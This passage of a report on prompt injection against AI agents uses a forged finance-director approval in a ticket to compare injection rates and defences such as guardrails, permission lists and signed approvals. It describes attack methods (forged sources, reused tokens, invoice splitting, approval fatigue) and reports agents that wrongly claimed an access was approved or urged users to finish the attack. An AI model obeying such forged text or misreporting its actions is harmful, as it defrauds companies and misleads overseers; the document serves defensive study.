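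An employee who read the note in the ticket would have the same difficulty as the agent, so the way language models process text is only part of the problem. The main difference with an agent is probably scale. A criminal who deceives one accounts clerk has to start again with the next company, but one support assistant serves a vast number of Instagram accounts, so a method that worked on one account could be posted on Telegram and used on many others. Scale also helps the defender, because Meta could change the assistant once for everybody, while a company has to train its clerks one by one.

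The FBI's figures show how profitable this deception is when the victim is a person. None of the ten largest categories covers deceived AI agents, so the figures can't show how much of the fraud has moved to them. The three cases can't show this either. A case report can establish that an agent accepted a false claim and how the claim reached it. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the failed attempts, and testing whether the earlier turns mattered would require repeating the attack without them.

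### Injection rates in system cards

AI developers run many attacks on a model before they release it, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested the model. The most useful comparison comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The comparison uses a benchmark of indirect prompt injections by the security firm Gray Swan. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts.

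| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The single-attempt rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% would give about 3%, above the measured 2.0%. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss, although it comes from a company reporting on its competitors.

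Results also depend heavily on the surface, meaning the kind of software the agent works in. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 separates its injection results by surface and other developers' cards don't. The next table shows some of the figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The safeguards in the table are extra protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

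| Model and surface | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The same model could thus have a perfect result on one surface and fail more often than not on another. A company that chose Opus 4.6 for its coding result and then had it operate accounting software through the screen would have relied on the wrong test result. The two coding tests may not have been equally hard, because the attack on Opus 4.8 adapted to the model's responses, so the difference between their figures does not establish a decline from one model to the next.

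Anthropic's later models did much better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, though a model that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of passing all 129. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. All these figures predate the models announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

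The Opus 5.5 card also reports that, in coding and computer-use settings without Anthropic's production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Even though a company's clerks are mostly honest, this matters if an attacker can make a ticket look like a message from the clerk, because the model could then still stop the attack by refusing the request as malicious.

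None of these rates is broken down by the type of claim in the hostile text, so they don't show how often a model acted on a false approval. Even when the overall rate is low, the rate for this type of attack could be much higher. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 almost never obeyed planted commands, but about half of the attacks with forged data succeeded.

The number of attempts can't stand in for a sequence of turns either, because the payments agent reads only one note, after a hold and some unrelated work. The cards do describe tests over several turns, but these measure whether a user can lead the model into harmful answers over a long conversation. The summary for Opus 5.5 lists subjects such as biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations, and Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 introduces a set on election integrity. The payments case is different because the clerk,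 who is the user, asks for nothing harmful, and the thief takes no part in the conversation.

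## Tests of defences

A company that deploys the payments agent has little control over how well its model resists a forged approval, but it can decide what else must happen before money leaves the account. Researchers have tested defences at four points: the model's judgement, software that keeps outside text from influencing decisions, the service that carries out the action, and a person who confirms it. Each addresses some of the following failures but not others.

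| Failure | Example in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| False claim | A note in the ticket reports an approval that the director never gave |
| Forged source | Text in the ticket imitates a message from the clerk or a record from the payment system |
| Stale permission | The director approved the payment and later withdrew her approval |
| Reused token | The agent presents a token that an approval service issued for a different payment |

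### Written rules and the model's judgement

Anthropic's rule that Claude should treat instructions in tool results as "information rather than as commands" also covers other agents. When Claude delegates work to subagents, which are further copies of the model, their answers are input and don't have a principal's authority. An approval relayed by a subagent is therefore only a report that approval was given. In the vending machine experiment, the chief executive agent similarly learned of the forged board decision from the agent it supervised.

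An April edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks platform rules highest. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) gives the full ranking as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. A ticket is untrusted text, so it ranks last. But the forged note contains no instruction for the ranking to overrule. OpenAI also intends the scheme to cover instructions that leave details open, where an agent should fill the gaps while carefully controlling side effects. The clerk's rule is one of these, because it doesn't specify what counts as proof that the director agreed.

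These rules leave the agent to judge whether a relayed approval is good enough. Claude can't avoid that judgment by refusing every relayed approval, because Anthropic regards excessive caution as harmful rather than as a safe default. An agent that followed the constitution well would probably hold the payment and ask.

Training models to rank their sources has given uneven results. In the experiments described earlier, a model with extra safety training acted on false claims of authority more often than the model it was based on, and training against one kind of forged sender didn't carry over to another. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's newer tests show better resistance to direct injection, where the attack comes from the user, but the clerk in the payments example isn't the attacker. *What You Approve Is What Executes*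 (Weng, 2026) concludes that training models to rank their sources makes them less susceptible but can't make them immune.

A company can also state the rule in the agent's instructions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this on agents operating a web browser in which the user was already signed in. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A short note on the page presented an outside program's request for access to the account as a required first step. The agent followed the link and approved the access in all 53 runs without a defence. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish pending set-up work, and the page supplied the address that would receive the account's billing data. The agent registered the address in all 20 runs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When Hossen replaced the hostile note with a harmless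 one, no agent took such an action in 92 runs.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise access. The agent still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. With so few runs, that drop could easily be due to chance.

With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code, named the parties' roles in the web addresses and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 7 against 1 only about 2% of the time. Since an attacker won't label a ticket as untrusted, a company that tested its instruction on clearly labelled pages could become much too confident in it.

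Another of Hossen's tests resembles the example of the new bank details. The user authorised access to one account, but the page requested access to a different account with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and did not approve access in any of 8 runs, although it had approved access in every attack where the user's task named no account. GPT-5.5 seems to catch a wrong value when it contradicts the user's request but not when the request gives no value to compare it with, though the notes in the two tests also differed. If the clerk had typed the supplier's account number in her first message, a model like this might well have caught the change, but nothing she typed contradicts the claim that the director approved.

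The model's judgement gives some protection against false claims but less against forged sources, which are designed to disguise who is speaking. The model can detect a withdrawn permission only if the withdrawal appears in its context. The payment system has to check whether a token has already been used.

### Keeping the ticket out of the decision

A developer can prevent the ticket from reaching the part of the system that chooses actions, rather than rely on the model to resist it. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to do this. According to Weng's summary, CaMeL controls how information flows, starting from the user's trusted request, and FIDES labels data for confidentiality and integrity and limits how much of it can pass.

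Applied to the payments agent, CaMeL would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and a list of the tools, but no tickets, emails or records. It writes a short program for the whole job.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps track of where every value came from.
3. When the program needs something from a ticket, a second model reads the ticket and returns an answer. This model has no tools.
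4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origin of the values in it against a policy, such as a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register.

In the third message, the clerk asks for answers to supplier tickets, so the planning model writes a program that reads each ticket and sends a reply, with no payment step. The second model may treat the forged note as genuine, but it can only return text for the reply.

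The protection is weaker if the clerk asks for the invoices and the tickets together. The planning model might then write a program that pays if it finds the director's approval in the tickets. The planning model would never read the note, but the note would still determine whether the program pays. To prevent this, the interpreter has to treat the decision itself as based on a ticket and refuse the payment for that reason.

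FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent choose each step as it works. Once a ticket enters the context, the system treats later decisions as possibly influenced by an outsider, and a policy can refuse any payment that follows from them. To keep working, the agent can leave the ticket outside its context and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. Limiting the length of the answer helps against planted commands, which need more words, but not against a false approval, which can be a single "yes". The system must therefore keep the "yes" labelled as a claim from a ticket.

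Both designs can stop forged sources as well as false claims, because software outside the model attaches the labels. A passage in the ticket that imitates the clerk still carries the ticket's label. But the software has to assign the right label, and in OpenClaw's group chats it gave strangers' messages the same role as the owner's. Labels also don't show whether trusted information is still current. If the director withdrew her approval, the original record would still come from a trusted source.

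As with the travel refund, the drawback is that the system also holds the payment when the director really approved it by email. A hold doesn't have to be final, though. The policy can let an email prompt the agent to look for an approval without counting the email as one. The agent would then query the payment system or send the director a request through a channel that outsiders can't write to, and pay only if it found or received approval there.

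This reply works well for the $48,000 invoice, because the company knows who must approve it and can set up a way to reach her. It works less well for a travel refund that depends on a department head who only uses email. Even if no one attacks the trusted channel, a help-desk employee can read the forged note and type the approval into the payment system himself, and the system will then label a false claim as trusted. A company can avoid this by letting only the director create such records.

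### When a second model applies the rule

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser form of separation, in which the agent reads everything but a second model, called a guardrail, judges each action before it takes effect. Under the guardrail's rules, only the company's own settings and the authenticated user's request can authorise a new action with serious consequences. The guardrail can use facts from tool results and earlier approvals, but it cannot treat either as permission for such an action.

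The researchers developed the guardrail's more detailed rules by running it against an attacking model, and both revised their written notes after each round. They then tested it on new scenarios in which the attacker could alter incoming messages and tool results and could read every refusal. The attacker had five attempts at each scenario, and a goal counted as reached if any attempt reached it. The table shows scenarios with an honest user.

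| Agent | Guardrail model | Attack success | User's task completed during attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 66.3% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-32B | 19.5% | 78.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 73.9% | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.0% | 88.2% | 93.8% |
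| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-32B | 21.0% | 79.7% | 81.8% |

With a strong guardrail model, attack success fell by at least 80% in relative terms, and the agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before. With the weaker Qwen3-32B as the guardrail, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 12 percentage points. The guardrail still makes mistakes because it is a language model reading text that an attacker helped write. Even in the best combination, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, which is a high rate for payments of $48,000.

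The message a guardrail returns after blocking an action also affects whether the agent can finish the task and whether an attacker can get around the block. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to adjust her rent payment to match a notice from her landlord. The notice contains a genuine increase and a forged change of recipient, and the guardrail blocks the resulting payment. If the message gives no reason, the agent abandons the rent increase too. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two records, the attacker forges a second record. The best message states that the user asked for a new amount, not a new recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the message doesn't reveal a condition that the attacker could meet with another claim.

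Hand-written guidance on explaining refusals raised the attack success rate to 39.3%, from 30.3% when the guardrail gave no explanation. With the guidance developed against the attacking model, attacks succeeded in 31.1% of cases, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their users' tasks than with no explanation.

The payments agent faces the same problem when it answers suppliers. It should tell the clerk that the $48,000 invoice is waiting for the finance director. But if it gives a supplier the same explanation in a ticket reply, anyone who can read the ticket learns which approval to forge.

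### A list of permitted actions at the service

A check at the service that carries out the action can work even when the agent is completely fooled. Hossen built such a check, called the authority envelope gate. The envelope is a list of the exact actions that the user's task authorises, such as granting a named program access to a named account. The service receives the list before the agent opens any page. Pages can't change the list, and the service rejects every request that isn't on it.

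With the gate in place, the agents still tried to carry out the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs. Some tried again after a rejection, so they sent 103 requests in total, and the service rejected every one. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the action, and the service allowed it every time.

The 70 rejections were certain by design, since the list for an attacked task was empty. It is more informative that the agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, which means the model provided none of the protection. The 73 successes show that the gate can allow permitted actions, but only when the list-building program already recognised the task's wording. A program that built such lists from free text would block some permitted actions and allow some unauthorised ones, and Hossen didn't test one. The experiment also used his own server, which had the information that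 an agent was driving the browser.

The gate also blocks some legitimate work. When a user asks an agent to complete whatever set-up tasks a guide describes, the request doesn't include an address, so the service would reject both genuine and hostile addresses. The user would then have to repeat the request with the address in it.

The clerk's first message has the same weakness. She asks the agent to pay the open invoices but names no supplier, amount or account, so a list made only from her words would be empty, and payments for the four small invoices would fail too. The company could instead build the list from its own records, with an entry for each invoice of up to $10,000 that includes the supplier's account on file. The director would add an entry for the $48,000 invoice when she approved it. Hossen's list never changes after the agent starts, so the design would have to be extended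 with a way to add entries during a session that neither the agent nor anyone writing in a ticket could use.

A list like this stops false claims and forged sources, because neither can add an entry. It stops a stale permission only if the director removes her entry when she changes her mind. Entries must also be removed after use, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

### Approvals tied to one exact action

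European payment rules already require a bank's confirmation code to depend on the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code stops working. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an agent's approvals need the same property. They say an approval offers protection only if it covers exactly the action the system then executes and someone who controls the agent can't produce it.

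Their reference design, ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a machine the agent can't reach. For the $48,000 invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The gateway turns the proposal into a standard record containing the amount, the account and every other detail.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the record, a short string that in practice changes whenever any detail changes.
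3. The director's phone displays the details. If she agrees, the phone signs the approval, including the digest, with a key stored on it.
4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the record it stored in step 1, whatever the agent sends next.

The note in the ticket has no effect on these steps because it isn't a signature. An approval for the supplier's usual account wouldn't match a payment to the new one, since the digests would differ. If the director confirms a payment at ten o'clock and somebody changes the supplier's account on file at eleven, the money still goes to the account she saw, because her approval contains the account number itself.

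Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks that follow a real approval: changing the details, using the approval twice, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. These were scripted attacks on a system designed to stop them, so the result is unsurprising. The researchers also proved ASU's main properties with a program that checks security protocols, assuming that the approver decides from the trusted display, that only she can register her first key, and that the page shows her the details accurately.

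Payment mandates are a working example of signed approvals. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a mandate for a particular purchase after seeing it on a trusted screen. She can also sign an open mandate, which sets limits on purchases the agent makes while she is away. When Kodathala and colleagues attacked Google's reference code, it rejected every attempt to alter the amount or payee of a mandate.

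They found two weaknesses around the signature. Google's sample screen shows the user a payee name that the merchant chooses, but the mandate covers an identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user. Also, two payments that are each within a mandate's budget can together exceed it unless the developer keeps a running total. In the invoice case, the first weakness could lead the director to sign a valid mandate for a thief whose display name matched the supplier's.

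The table compares three checks that a payment system could make, assuming that it works as designed and that nobody deceives the director herself.

| Check | False claim | Forged source | Stale permission | Reused token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token that names no particular payment | Stops it only if the approval service checks with the director | Same | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| List of permitted payments | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it only if the director can remove entries | Uses no token, but must delete paid entries |
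| Signed approval for one payment, with an expiry time | Stops it | Stops it | Limits it to the time before expiry | Stops it |

Most developers don't get the protection in the last row by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. In eight of them, the researchers could test whether an approval stayed tied to its action. Three passed and one passed partly. In the other four, someone with access to the paused session or its stored history could change what the agent did after the approval. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. A careful developer can close many of these gaps, but adding a pause for approval isn't enough alone.

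### Filters combined with a payment check

Zhao and colleagues built a two-layer defence for their OpenClaw benchmark. The first layer filters prompts and retrieved text before the model reads them. The second checks each tool call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

The researchers tested the defence with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model. It intercepted every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1.00% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. The researchers built the defence for this benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. They count a call sent for review as intercepted, so the result holds only if the reviewer decides correctly.

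The first layer would probably miss the forged note, which contains no command to filter out. The second could still catch the payment if company policy required review of all large payments. Triggering that review wouldn't require detecting the forgery, because the policy would also apply to payments the director had really approved. The outcome would depend on who reviewed the payment and what they saw.

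### What the approver sees

Approval screens often show the agent's own description of its next action, so an attacker who controls the agent also controls that description. Weng calls for consent integrity, which means that software the agent can't influence must show the person the real action, and that only that action may run under the person's approval.

Displaying an action faithfully is hard for agents that run commands on a computer, because the effect of a command may be difficult to work out. Weng built a prototype that explains commands and warns the user when it can't. On a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and each of those would interrupt the user. Trusting more programs would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through. A payment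 is much easier to display faithfully, because the amount and the account number describe most of what it does.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the display matters by having 15 current language models act as approvers. In one example, the user wanted a report emailed to her boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when a trusted display listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted display.

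The fuller display also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the experiment, since 88 of the 103 were objections to placeholder text that the researchers had used for the contents of messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

A trusted display helps only if the approver uses it. In a simulation where the agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an approver who saw only the agent's description, and 3% of the time against one who compared the trusted display with the task. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the rate stayed at 54% despite the trusted display. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. For the $48,000 invoice, the director's screen should therefore show the amount,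 the supplier and the full account number, and warn her that the account is new. It shouldn't include the agent's statement that she has already approved the payment.

The agent can also influence people outside the approval screen. In 49 of the 53 runs in which Hossen's gate stopped the access request, the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step for the reader. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. If the payments agent told the clerk that the invoice only needed her confirmation, she might complete the fraud herself, so the service should report its refusals to her directly.

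### How often to ask

TechRepublic recommends that human approval remain mandatory for payments, but people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. An attacker can exploit this by having the agent ask repeatedly until somebody agrees. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven runtimes for a limit on the number of requests and found none. In five of them, a single turn produced 20 requests at once.

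ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, repeated requests always succeeded without such limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The limits give the attacker fewer chances, but any remaining request can still be approved by mistake.

Asking for approval less often may help if the company chooses the right occasions. The researchers simulated approvers who became more likely to agree with each successive request in a session. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successes under the last policy were actions the system had allowed without asking. The four-point difference between the last two policies is too small to show which is better, especially as their order changes with the assumptions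 about fatigue. All the approvers in this study were simulations or language models, so these rates don't measure how often real people approve attacks by mistake.

The clerk's $10,000 rule already limits how often the director has to decide, but a thief could avoid it by splitting the $48,000 into five invoices of $9,600. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting a payment always succeeded when the system checked each part separately and never succeeded when it also limited the total over a period. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in current systems. The company should also require approval for any payment to a new account, however small, because the thief has to change the account but can keep each payment small.

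Stored approvals can undo these precautions. ASU lets an approver allow similar actions in future, within limits that she signs. In the simulation where the agent tried to extend such a permission to a new recipient, the standing permission protected an approver who missed small changes, because the gateway blocked the extension. For an approver who sometimes approved without reading, it raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because carelessly approving the permission once also allowed its later uses.

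ASU sends approval requests to a separate phone, but in these experiments a trusted display on the agent's own computer worked equally well. A separate phone should help when an attack takes control of that computer's display, which none of these attacks did. For the invoice, which person is asked matters more than which device is used. The clerk can confirm that she wants the supplier paid, but she can't give the director's approval, and after reading the same ticket she might believe that the director had already given it.

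Even the director may not know whose account it is. A trusted display would show her the account number the payment would go to, but to find out whether it was the supplier's, she would have to compare it with an earlier invoice or call the supplier on a number the company already had. If she approved without checking, the thief would receive the money even though her signature was genuine and the payment matched what she had signed.
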